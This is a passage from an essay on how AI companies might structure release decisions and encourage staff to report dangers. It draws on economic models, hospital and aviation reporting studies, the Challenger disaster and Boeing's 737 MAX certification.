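VoxDev's *Autonomy*, the researchers' own summary, suggests that checking purchases in advance probably does more harm than good in many places. It recommends more autonomy, with rigorous checks afterwards.

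Because the researchers assigned autonomy at random, this experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the shuttle investigation or the carrier research. But buying paper is very different from releasing a frontier model. The officials made many small purchases whose prices the researchers could compare. A bad one wasted little public money, and an auditor could deal with it a month later, whereas no later check can undo a release that has helped someone make a weapon.

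The experiment is more relevant to the many small approvals inside an AI company. If a security reviewer takes three weeks to approve each extra test, testers will probably run fewer of them. The company could give each team a set amount of computing power for safety tests that need no permission, then inspect a sample of those tests afterwards. The experiment measured prices and delays, not how well anyone judged danger, so before removing a reviewer from riskier work, the company would need to know whether the delays came from obstruction or from careful checking.

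### False alarms

The more people can stop a launch, the more often someone will do so by mistake. If each of 20 employees has an independent 2 per cent chance of mistakenly stopping a safe launch, at least one will do so about 33 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). With 100 employees, the figure is about 87 per cent. After several false alarms, colleagues may also take the next warning less seriously.

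The delay from mistaken stops depends heavily on how long each stop lasts. If someone could resolve every mistaken stop within a day, the 20 employees would delay the average safe launch by less than half a day. A company could let any tester stop work for one day, but require a second person from outside the launch team to extend the stop. It would still have to protect testers who raise false alarms, as the navy did, because people who expect to be blamed for a mistake will wait until they are certain.

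To keep executives from simply waiting out a short stop, the company could require a written answer to the tester's question before work resumes.

### Inconsistent standards

Local teams may judge the same risk differently. One might release a model that answers 5 per cent of dangerous questions, while another allows at most 1 per cent, and attackers would choose the more permissive product.

Leaving decisions to a company's divisions can work better than centralising them even when coordination is very important, provided that the divisions' interests do not conflict too much. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) found this in a model of a company whose divisions must both adapt to local conditions and coordinate with each other. When coordination matters more, division managers have more reason to be honest with one another, but they communicate less well with headquarters.

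That result applies to teams that need each other's cooperation, but it applies less well if a team gains customers by being more permissive while the public bears the risk. A company could get some consistency without losing what local teams know by setting a minimum standard centrally and letting those teams be stricter but not laxer.

### Teams that want to release

People close to the work also stand to gain from it. A team that has spent a year on a model may want to see people use it, and its members may own shares that would rise after a successful launch. In the customer example, such a team has a large *b*, and an executive who delegates the release decision to it will do worse than one who decides alone.

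Moving the decision to the top does not help if the executive is just as eager to launch. Dessein finds that a boss should sometimes delegate to an intermediary instead of the best-informed subordinate. In an AI company, the intermediary could be a safety lead who understands the tests but whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch.

Giving an eager team the power to stop the work has little effect, good or bad, because the team will rarely use it. It matters a great deal whether the team holds this power jointly or each member holds it individually. In the imagined company, the tester's colleagues wanted to keep to the schedule and could have outvoted the tester. If each tester had had the right to hold back a result, one who cared about the missing attempts would have been enough.

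## Do severe consequences make staff keep quiet?

A tester who has the right to hold back a result may hesitate to use that right if doing so would set off a six-month pause. The chance that a company stops a dangerous release is the chance that someone reports the danger multiplied by the chance that the company acts on the report. Heavier consequences can make the company more likely to act on a report while making staff less likely to file one.

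In an invented example, a company with a binding gate acts on every report, but its staff dread the pause and report only 30 per cent of dangers, so it stops 30 per cent of dangerous releases. At a company with a flexible gate, staff report 70 per cent of dangers and executives act on 60 per cent of the reports, which stops 42 per cent of dangerous releases (0.7 × 0.6). If those executives acted on only 40 per cent of the reports, they would stop 28 per cent, slightly fewer than the binding gate. The two gates stop the same share when executives act on about 43 per cent of the reports (0.3 ÷ 0.7).

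Mandatory tests can reverse the result. If these tests independently reveal half of all dangers, the company with the binding gate learns of 65 per cent (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) and stops every one. The company with the flexible gate learns of 85 per cent (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) but acts on only 60 per cent of those, so it stops 51 per cent of all dangers. With these figures, the binding gate stops more dangers than the flexible one once the tests reveal more than about 23 per cent of them.

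How much a company relies on volunteers therefore matters a great deal. Assuming independence is also generous. In the imagined company, the official test was at fault, and only the tester's note could correct it.

The reporting rates of 30 and 70 per cent are guesses. Research on other workplaces gives some idea of whether consequences can change reporting that much, but most of it covers consequences for the person who reports rather than for the company.

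### Paying for bad news

In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) model a manager whose employee finds out early that a project may fail. The employee decides how hard to work, sees the project's chance of success, and then reports to the manager, truthfully or not. Besides this report, the manager sees only the project's outcome, not the employee's effort or evidence.

If the employer's response to a warning doesn't affect whether the project succeeds, she can get honest predictions without paying extra for them. She can pay a bonus for success regardless of what the employee predicted, which leaves the employee with no reason to lie. She can still use the warning, for example by licensing a rival technology in case the project fails.

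If a manager cancels a project, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, and she loses her only evidence of how hard the employee worked. An employee who earns a bonus only for success will hide bad news, since even a small chance of a bonus is better than none. The manager therefore has to pay for warnings. Levitt and Snyder find that she should pay more for a warning than for a failure that came without one, but less than for a success. Because a lazy employee can collect the payment for a warning, she also has to raise the bonus for success to keep employees working hard.

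Their formulas show how expensive this can become. Suppose a successful project earns a company $60 million and a failed one loses $60 million. If the team is careless, the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If the team is careful, it gets the better of two such draws, which averages 67 per cent, but the extra care takes effort its members value at $1 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, the cheapest bonuses that keep the team careful and honest.

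| Policy | Bonus for success | Bonus for a warning that ends the project | Average return before bonuses | Average bonus | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | 6.0 | None | 20.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Cancel if the chance of success is below 50% | 12.0 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Cancel if the chance of success is below 33% | 8.1 | 2.7 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 18.2 |

Projects with less than an even chance of success lose money on average, so cancelling all of them gives the best return before bonuses. But the company keeps more after paying bonuses if it cancels only those with less than about a one-in-three chance. It has to promise beforehand to let some projects continue that it expects to lose money on.

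That promise is hard to keep, because a manager who hears that a project has a 40 per cent chance of success will want to cancel it. A team that foresees this will want more money before it admits the figure. A company that cannot commit itself therefore gets the result in the middle row. If $50 million were at stake instead of $60 million, such a company would do slightly better never to ask for warnings, keeping $12.7 million instead of $12.3 million. Levitt and Snyder point out that the manager can avoid the problem by keeping the same bonuses and letting the employee decide whether to cancel. This is another argument for giving power to people close to the work.

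The model gives less support to letting a dangerous AI release go ahead. In the model, the company bears all the losses, and the bonuses are large enough to matter relative to those losses. As the losses grow, the best policy moves towards cancelling every bad project and paying staff whatever is needed to get honest reports. A company whose release could help someone kill thousands of people should be willing to pay a great deal for a warning.

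In the theory, a pause also weakens the link between a team's work and its results much more than a second test does, because the company may never find out how the original launch would have gone. A second test adds evidence without ending the project. This is another reason to make extra testing the immediate response to a doubt, as in the imagined company's two-week review.

Unlike Levitt and Snyder's employee, the tester did not build the model and should not lose a bonus if it turns out to be dangerous. Levitt and Snyder say that independent auditors, for example, can report bad news freely because they did not cause it. But they add that an auditor who later notices having missed a fraud has a reason to hide the mistake. The tester's colleagues were in this position, because admitting that the model needed ten attempts would also mean admitting that they had run a poor test.

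Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test their model directly, and supported it with anecdotes. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* reports laboratory experiments on a simpler situation, in which one person chooses whether to disclose information to another. People disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other person to react. Recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Executives who hear no bad news about a model could make the same mistake, and they get little feedback because they launch only a few frontier models a year. Participants did not risk a career or a friendship, so the experiments may understate how much people withhold at work.

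### Punishing people who fail to report

A company could punish anyone who knew of a danger and kept quiet, instead of rewarding warnings. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) shows how this can go wrong in banking. Banks must report transactions that might be money laundering. The US government fines a bank that misses a real case, but not one that reports an innocent customer.

Suppose 1 per cent of a bank's transfers are money laundering, and its software flags 90 per cent of these along with 10 per cent of the innocent ones. A flagged transfer then has about an 8 per cent chance of being money laundering, and an unflagged one about 0.1 per cent. Each report costs the bank $100 to write, and prosecutors uncover one in ten of the cases it fails to report.

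If the fine is $100,000, keeping quiet about a flagged transfer costs the bank $833 on average, which is more than the cost of a report, so the bank files one. Keeping quiet about an unflagged transfer costs only $11, so the bank does not report it. If the government raises the fine to $1 million, keeping quiet about an unflagged transfer costs $112, which is also more than the cost of a report, so the bank reports everything. A reported transfer then has a 1 per cent chance of being money laundering, the same as one picked at random, and investigators learn nothing from the reports.

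Takáts proposes lower fines and a small fee for each report, so that banks also lose money by reporting innocent customers. He finds that the fine should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime more thoroughly, which makes the bank more likely to be caught failing to report. A higher fine on top of this would push the bank into reporting everything.

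The American figures fit his theory. Fines rose in the decade before his paper, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of the amount of laundering were stable. But much else changed in those years, including what investigators looked for after the September 2001 attacks, so the fall in prosecutions is weak evidence that the reports had got worse.

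In Italy, by contrast, banks filed more suspicious transaction reports after an inspection, particularly if the authorities followed it up with some kind of action. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found this using confidential records from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money laundering authority. It compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period, which helps to remove the effect of anything that altered reporting everywhere. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the theory of crying wolf would suggest.

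The two findings can both be true. In Takáts's model, a bank that faces no fine does not look for money laundering, and only an excessive fine makes the reports useless. Italian inspectors may have applied moderate pressure.

An AI company that dismissed people for failing to mention a danger would probably receive a great many caveats. The tester's note might be one of 200, and the drafter of the risk report would have a better excuse for leaving it out. Takáts assumes that a bank cannot fit everything it knows into a short report, but a tester can explain why a doubt matters and how many more attempts would settle it. The company could punish people for concealing a result that they knew the policy required them to record, without punishing every failure to speculate.

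### Drug errors in hospitals

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found in a 1996 study that hospital units with good leaders had more recorded drug errors, though she had expected them to make fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the study. Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential written reports. Units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Edmondson compared these rates with a survey that 159 of 289 staff returned. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its staff's rating of their nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

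Either the better-led units made more mistakes, or their staff were more willing to admit them. Edmondson favours the second explanation, and the way investigators learned of each error supports it. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only because someone volunteered them, and 0.31 with errors that also showed up in the charts. With eight units, the second correlation could easily be chance. Drug harm that involved no mistake was unrelated to leadership. Another researcher, who had not seen the error rates, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit.

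The atmosphere differed between these units, even within the same hospital. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the stricter units: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the more open units, nurse managers often talked about their own mistakes.

But Edmondson's direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with error rates, which was not statistically significant. She also acknowledged that she could not separate the mistakes people made from those somebody detected. Her study covered eight units and was not an experiment, so it could not show that a kinder manager would cause a unit to report more.

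A much larger study found the opposite pattern. Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units of 13 hospitals and found that units with better everyday safety practices reported fewer medication errors and patient falls. Careful staff can make fewer mistakes but report a larger share of them, so the number of reports can rise or fall. A unit that makes 100 errors and reports 20 per cent of them records 20. A more careful unit that makes 40 errors would record 24 if it reported 60 per cent, but only 16 if it reported 40 per cent. An AI company that counted its staff's warnings would have the same difficulty telling whether a year with few warnings was a safe one.

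Strict enforcement might discourage people from admitting that they broke a rule. Relias Media's *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says* describes a study of this conflict by Hannes Leroy and his colleagues, who surveyed 54 nursing teams at four Belgian hospitals and followed up after six months. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer treatment errors, while teams in which people felt safe to speak reported more. Teams tended to score higher on both safety priority and feeling safe to speak when their head nurses personally followed the safety rules they enforced. A company may therefore be able to have both strict rules and candid staff. Because this was a survey, however, the head nurses may not have caused the difference.

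Edmondson developed the idea of psychological safety in a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. In teams with more psychological safety, members were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss mistakes, and teams that did more of these things performed better. An AI company wants the same behaviour from its testers. But good performance may also make it easier for a team to talk about mistakes, and a survey cannot easily rule that out.

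Interviews give a better idea of why people keep quiet. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in a variety of industries for a 2003 study. Of these, 85 per cent remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers, which could damage relationships they valued. Forty people are too few to show how common silence is, and the 85 per cent includes anyone who remembered a single occasion. But the fears they described were mostly about ordinary working life, so a company could remove every automatic pause without making testers less afraid of annoying a manager.

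### Reporting mistakes in Danish aviation

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers often failed to report that two aircraft had come too close together, because they feared punishment if they were partly to blame, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. Denmark then passed a law that protected controllers, pilots and others from prosecution and discipline if they reported an incident within 72 hours. The law also made it an offence to reveal who had reported.

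Danish air traffic controllers reported roughly three times as many losses of separation, the cases in which aircraft came too close, in the first year as in the year before. GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, records a rise from 15 to between 40 and 50. The usual summary of the result instead gives the group's figures for reports of all kinds, which rose from 15 to 980. All 15 of the earlier reports therefore seem to have been losses of separation, and most of the 980 were about other things, such as technical faults and small departures from procedure, that controllers had not previously reported.

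Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent, according to *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to an international conference. The authorities received 3,617 reports from all of Danish aviation in 2002, about 24 per cent of them concerning air traffic.

These are large effects, but the law changed several things at once. It gave people who reported immunity and confidentiality. It also made reporting compulsory and set a fine for failing to report. The authorities published lists of what people had to report. Air traffic control set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, who told people what had happened to their reports and briefed controllers twice a year. These other changes also gave controllers reasons to report, so nobody can tell from the totals how much of the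 rise came from immunity.

An earlier episode shows more clearly what confidentiality contributed. In 1997, freedom of information rules forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998, reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. In the Netherlands, prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers after a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam in 1998 when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. The court found that the controllers were not free of blame but did not punish them. Reports from Dutch controllers still fell by 50 per cent, as Moxon reported for FlightGlobal.

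Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern more generally. They write that every reporting system that became confidential saw a huge increase in reports, and that reports fell sharply or almost stopped when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who made them. These are all before-and-after comparisons, without a similar group that kept the old rules. But reporting rose when people gained protection and fell when they lost it, in more than one country, so coincidence is unlikely. The Dutch case also suggests that a prosecution can frighten people even if it ends without a penalty.

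It is harder to show that flying became safer. A rise in reports could also mean that more things were going wrong, although GAIN Working Group E treats any rise as a healthy sign. Christensen lists 23 cases in 2002 of private aircraft entering a runway when they should not have, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. After the early reports drew attention to the problem, the authority began a campaign against it in autumn 2002. It found that most of the cases came from leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout.

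This is how a reporting system ought to work. Total reports stayed high, averaging about 3,700 a year, so pilots had not generally lost interest in reporting. But they could have become less willing to admit this particular mistake after a campaign against it. The jump from 23 to 52 is also hard to interpret, because the campaign may have made pilots more likely to report.

The Danish law removed most of the personal consequences of a report, and the collective consequences had always been small. A controller who admitted a mistake could expect interviews and perhaps a change in procedure, but not a six-month closure of Danish airspace. Denmark's experience is therefore good evidence that an AI company should protect an engineer who reports leaving a test environment connected to the internet, but it gives much less guidance about a tester whose finding could stop the company's main product.

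### The limits of immunity

Even in Denmark, a report can have unwelcome consequences. Immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. SKYbrary also explains that investigators may give a controller's name to management if they doubt the controller's competence. The employer can then order retraining, restrict the positions in which the controller works or withdraw the controller's certificate. These measures are meant to protect safety rather than to punish, but a controller who loses a job may still feel punished.

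Protection for people who report is narrower in the United States. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular from the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), invites pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to send reports to NASA, a third party that, unlike the FAA, cannot punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) keeps their identities confidential.

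A pilot who reports in time can also ask the FAA to waive the penalty for breaking a rule. Shackelford, a law firm, gives the limit as ten days under an earlier version of the circular. But the firm's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program* explains that the waiver covers only the penalty. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, and the waiver does not remove that finding.

The waiver does not apply if the pilot broke the rule deliberately, or if the FAA has found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the relevant agencies with the reporter's name attached.

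If an AI company copied these rules, it would protect an evaluator who miscounted the attempts but not one who knowingly cut them to meet a deadline. Forgiving deliberate shortcuts whenever someone admitted to them would encourage more of them. But executives may most need to hear about deliberate shortcuts taken under pressure, and the people who know most about them would have the least protection. Someone else on the team could report the shortcut without needing immunity, though they would have to accuse a colleague.

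Vague exceptions can also make immunity less believable. Alaska Airlines promised that it would generally not discipline staff who took part in an investigation of an error, but made an exception for a "series of errors" that showed a lack of care or professionalism. It defined a series as more than one error and left the judgement to managers. An employee with one old mistake on record could not be sure whether a second report would lead to discipline.

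According to GAIN Working Group E, New Zealand's aviation authority tried for years to punish only recklessness, but the law still made carelessness an offence. The authority believed that many people in the industry hesitated to report safety failures because its director could go back to enforcing the law as written. An AI company that promises protection at its executives' discretion should expect similar doubts, particularly if a report would embarrass those executives.

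### When everyone on the team loses

Workplace injuries are closer to the AI case because some employers reward a whole group for having none. If ten builders each lose a $500 bonus when anyone reports an injury, someone who reports a cut hand loses $500 and costs the other nine $4,500 in total. Even a builder who didn't care about the money might hesitate to let everyone else down. A tester whose warning would delay a launch is in much the same position, with far more money at stake.

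Workplace injuries do go unreported. In a 1999 study, Glenn Pransky and his colleagues surveyed 98 workers in high-risk jobs at three industrial sites. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85 per cent had symptoms they connected with their work, and 30 per cent had lost time or needed restricted duties. Managers said they wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries, but workers also gave other reasons for not reporting, including fear of reprisal and a belief that pain was a normal part of the job. Many of the symptoms may have been too mild to count as reportable injuries.

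The evidence that group rewards make staff keep quiet is weak. A 2013 survey of 1,020 US apprentice carpenters by Hester Lipscomb and her colleagues found that injury reporting was 50 per cent less common where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt. But it found little sign that rewards for a good safety record affected reporting, even though many of the carpenters said they feared reprisals. The US Government Accountability Office looked for research on the question in 2012 and found only two studies. Neither found a relationship between safety rewards and reporting, although several experts the office interviewed believed there was one.

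These results suggest that personal punishment silences people more than a shared loss does. However, safety rewards are usually small, and some of the schemes reward individuals instead of teams. A builder who loses a $500 bonus has much less reason to keep quiet than an employee whose shares might lose much of their value. The carpenters also described what usually happened on their sites, and sites that punish injuries may discourage speaking up in other ways too.

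Software projects resemble AI development more closely. A project manager who reports that a product is late or does not work may cause the company to delay or cancel it, which harms everyone involved. In a study published in 2007, Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed 56 software project managers. The managers estimated that they biased their status reports 60 per cent of the time and were more than twice as likely to make a project look better than it was as to make it look worse.

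That rate is very high for work that doesn't usually put lives at risk. It also shows that people can distort a report without withholding it. The evaluation team in the imagined company reported an accurate figure, so an executive who checked only for missing reports would have seen nothing wrong.

The survey cannot show how much of this bias came from fear of cancellation. A project manager may be optimistic by temperament, or may expect to solve a problem before anyone needs to know about it. The survey also covered only 56 managers, who described their own habits from memory. All of them ran their projects, so a bad report also reflected on them personally. An evaluator who did not build the model should feel less of this pressure, unless the evaluator reports to the people who did.

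### Binding and flexible gates

None of these studies compares a binding release gate with a flexible one. The Danish law changed what happened to the person who reported, and the hospital surveys measured how managers treated their staff. In the software survey, every project manager faced some risk of cancellation, but the survey didn't compare projects whose cancellation terms were fixed in advance with projects where the decision was left open. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic comes closer to the question, but it is one person's testimony about one company.

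A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving several hundred evaluators the same ambiguous results and asking each whether the model had crossed a threshold. It would tell a random half that a yes would stop all work for six months, and the other half that executives would decide what to do. Telling some people in each half that their managers would know who had said yes would separate fear for the company from fear for oneself. If 40 per cent said yes when the consequence was fixed and 60 per cent when executives would decide, the executives would have to act on at least two-thirds of the reports to stop as many releases as the fixed consequence would.

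The evaluators would know that no real launch depended on their answers, so the experiment would probably understate the pressure. A company could partly make up for this by using a file from one of its past models and recruiting people who had worked under the same kind of deadline.

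## Do standards slip when managers may use judgement, and do independent reviewers prevent it?

A flexible gate lets executives decide each time what a finding means. Suppose the imagined company's executives rely on single-attempt tests to release a model, and no disaster follows. The next team can cite that release as a precedent, and the team after that may not know that anyone wanted ten attempts. This is normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier ones caused no disaster.

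A run of successes is weak evidence of safety. If a fault has a 1 in 20 chance of destroying a spacecraft on each flight, six flights in a row will still succeed about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). A year without known incidents after an AI release may be even weaker evidence, because someone could misuse a model for months before anybody noticed.

### The Challenger launch

The idea comes from research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber-like O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets failed, and hot gas burned through the booster's wall.

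NASA had known for years that a failed seal could destroy a shuttle. In July 1985, it found damage to a backup seal, which meant the main seal in front of it had failed. NASA placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, but the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it six times in a row. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the senior officials who reviewed Challenger's readiness did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

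The day before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past them. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

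NASA's managers disliked this advice. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. A senior Thiokol executive, Jerry Mason, then told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA it could launch.

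The evidence was ambiguous. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, although Boisjoly thought the leak on the cold flight was much worse. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. Lund testified that Thiokol was used to proving that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". An AI company in Karnofsky's grey zone could also start requiring proof of danger rather than proof of safety without noticing, and it would then usually go ahead.

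Stanley Reinartz, a NASA manager on the call, testified that he had decided not to escalate the matter to the manager of the whole shuttle programme. The commission concluded that the people who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts.

### Misconduct or mistake?

The commission put much of the blame on managers who had kept information from their superiors. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, but did not tell senior officials or act quickly enough.

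The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* that she chose the Challenger disaster as an example of organisational misconduct, but changed her mind after years of work in an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She concluded that the managers had made a mistake while following the rules.

Members of the commission were angry about the waivers because they thought a launch constraint was meant to stop flights. Vaughan found that a constraint only required an extra review, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception NASA granted after that review. Managers and engineers had agreed for years that the seal damage was an acceptable risk. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it and decided how much they could tolerate, and the next successful flight became a precedent. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared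 the charts that justified earlier launches.

The two accounts also differ about the engineers' views that night. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching. According to Vaughan, 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the commission took public testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. Both may be right, since the participants were in three places and some may have supported the launch without saying so.

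Vaughan thinks senior officials missed the danger mainly because of how NASA passed information upwards. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued for a whole day over thick packages of charts, but by the top level the case had been cut to two pages and was covered in ten minutes. The drafter of an AI company's risk report does similar damage when they reduce a tester's note to half a sentence.

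When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people involved, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point. Vaughan's research helps explain why the call seemed unnecessary to Reinartz, but he could have chosen to telephone the programme manager.

If the commission was right, NASA mainly needed a rule that serious dissent must reach the top. On Vaughan's account, such a rule would have helped on the night before the launch but not in the preceding years, when hardly anyone dissented. NASA would have had to act earlier, when engineers first decided that some damage was tolerable. By the same reasoning, an AI company would have to compare each exception with the original standard, because each one looks small compared with the one before.

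Vaughan's account complicates the case for binding rules, because NASA already had a formal constraint and a procedure for waiving it. But the project manager who granted the waivers also had a schedule to keep. A stricter rule at an AI company could require a signature from someone outside the project and limit the number of waivers before the company had to fix the fault. NASA's reviews also did not always favour flying. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay to another launch.

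NASA also had independent safety reviewers, but they did not stop its standards from slipping. Outside regulators were free to object, but Vaughan explains that they inspected the programme only occasionally and learned of a problem only if NASA's own engineers considered it serious. Seventeen years after the Challenger accident, NASA lost Columbia after growing used to falling foam in much the same way.

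### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, relies on manufacturers' employees to do part of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees are called authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but they must act in the FAA's interests when they check a design. This gives the FAA help from people who know the aircraft in detail. However, an engineer who finds a problem may cost their own employer a great deal of money, and so may an evaluator at an AI company.

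Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, describes how an authorised representative handled a broken cockpit alert. The alert was meant to warn pilots when two sensors gave different readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In August 2017, Boeing recorded that the alert did not work on most of the MAX fleet. The representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 instead of telling the FAA immediately. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and kept delivering the aircraft.

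Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, but the head of the FAA later said that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX. The committee lists the missing alert as one of three missed chances to discover a faulty sensor on the aircraft that crashed in 2018. Boeing had a respectable reason for departing from the approved design, as people usually do when standards begin to slip.

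The committee also asked Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, whether the aircraft was safe because Boeing had followed the process. He answered that the certification process had determined that it was safe. NASA's managers had reasoned similarly about their waivers. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a completed risk report as evidence that the model was safe.

In November 2016, while the FAA was certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed the unit that did this work, and more than 520 members took part. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39 per cent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 per cent of those had perceived it in more than one situation. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles, and 29 per cent were "concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure".

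The survey measured employees' perceptions, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to respond. It does not show that pressure changed a decision about the MAX. But Boeing ran the survey for its own use, so the company had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

When Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39 per cent, he replied that 97 per cent understood how to report undue pressure. But employees can know the procedure without trusting it, and 29 per cent were worried about reporting. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 26 per cent understood how to report pressure and were worried about doing so (97 + 29 − 100).

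An engineer can also find the two roles impossible to combine. The Senate Commerce Committee describes a Mr Kucera, who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing General Electric's engines to pass the same tests. He said that doing both would cross a line that should not be crossed. An AI company would put its evaluators in the same position if it asked them both to get a model through its safety tests and to decide whether it had passed.

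### Did Boeing's reforms work?

After the crashes, Boeing set up an organisation to centralise its investigations of safety concerns and complaints about undue pressure. David Shepardson reported this in 2020, when the FAA proposed fining the company $1.25 million for allegedly putting such pressure on its certification staff.

The following year, the FAA interviewed some of these employees itself. Aviación al Día (2021) reports that 35 per cent of those interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. One said that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing", according to HeraldNet's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. It is unclear how many people the FAA interviewed, so the percentage may not represent the whole unit.

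In 2022, Boeing commissioned Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, to survey just over 1,000 engineers in the unit, and 71 per cent replied. The Spokesman-Review reports that 24 per cent were concerned about retaliation for speaking out. Soltes said that about 20 per cent of employees at any large multinational report this fear. The 24 per cent is lower than the 29 per cent found in 2016, but the two surveys may have asked different questions, so the fall is only weak evidence of progress.

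Fortune (2024) covered another study, which Congress ordered in 2020. The study's expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the unit's management. But managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay. The panel also found a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety. Weeks before the study came out, a door panel blew off a MAX in flight. Investigators found that bolts were missing after a repair at Boeing's factory, so the accident concerned manufacturing and doesn't show whether the certification reforms worked.

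An AI company that wants independent evaluators might therefore start by looking at who sets their pay. A separate reporting line helps less if the launch manager still influences the evaluators' bonuses.

Even the regulator's staff felt pressure from manufacturers. *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers* describes a survey that the research organisation Mitre sent to more than 7,000 people in the FAA's aviation safety group, about 25 per cent of whom responded. Employees said that manufacturers complained to the FAA's leaders or to Congress if safety staff got in their way, and many in the field thought those leaders cared too much about industry's business goals. The response rate was too low to show how common these opinions were, but the survey suggests that a company can still put pressure on reviewers it doesn't employ if it has influence with their bosses.

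### Approving drugs against a deadline

Deadlines can put pressure on reviewers who have no stake in the product. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and worked to target dates for deciding on their applications. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up just before these deadlines. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times.

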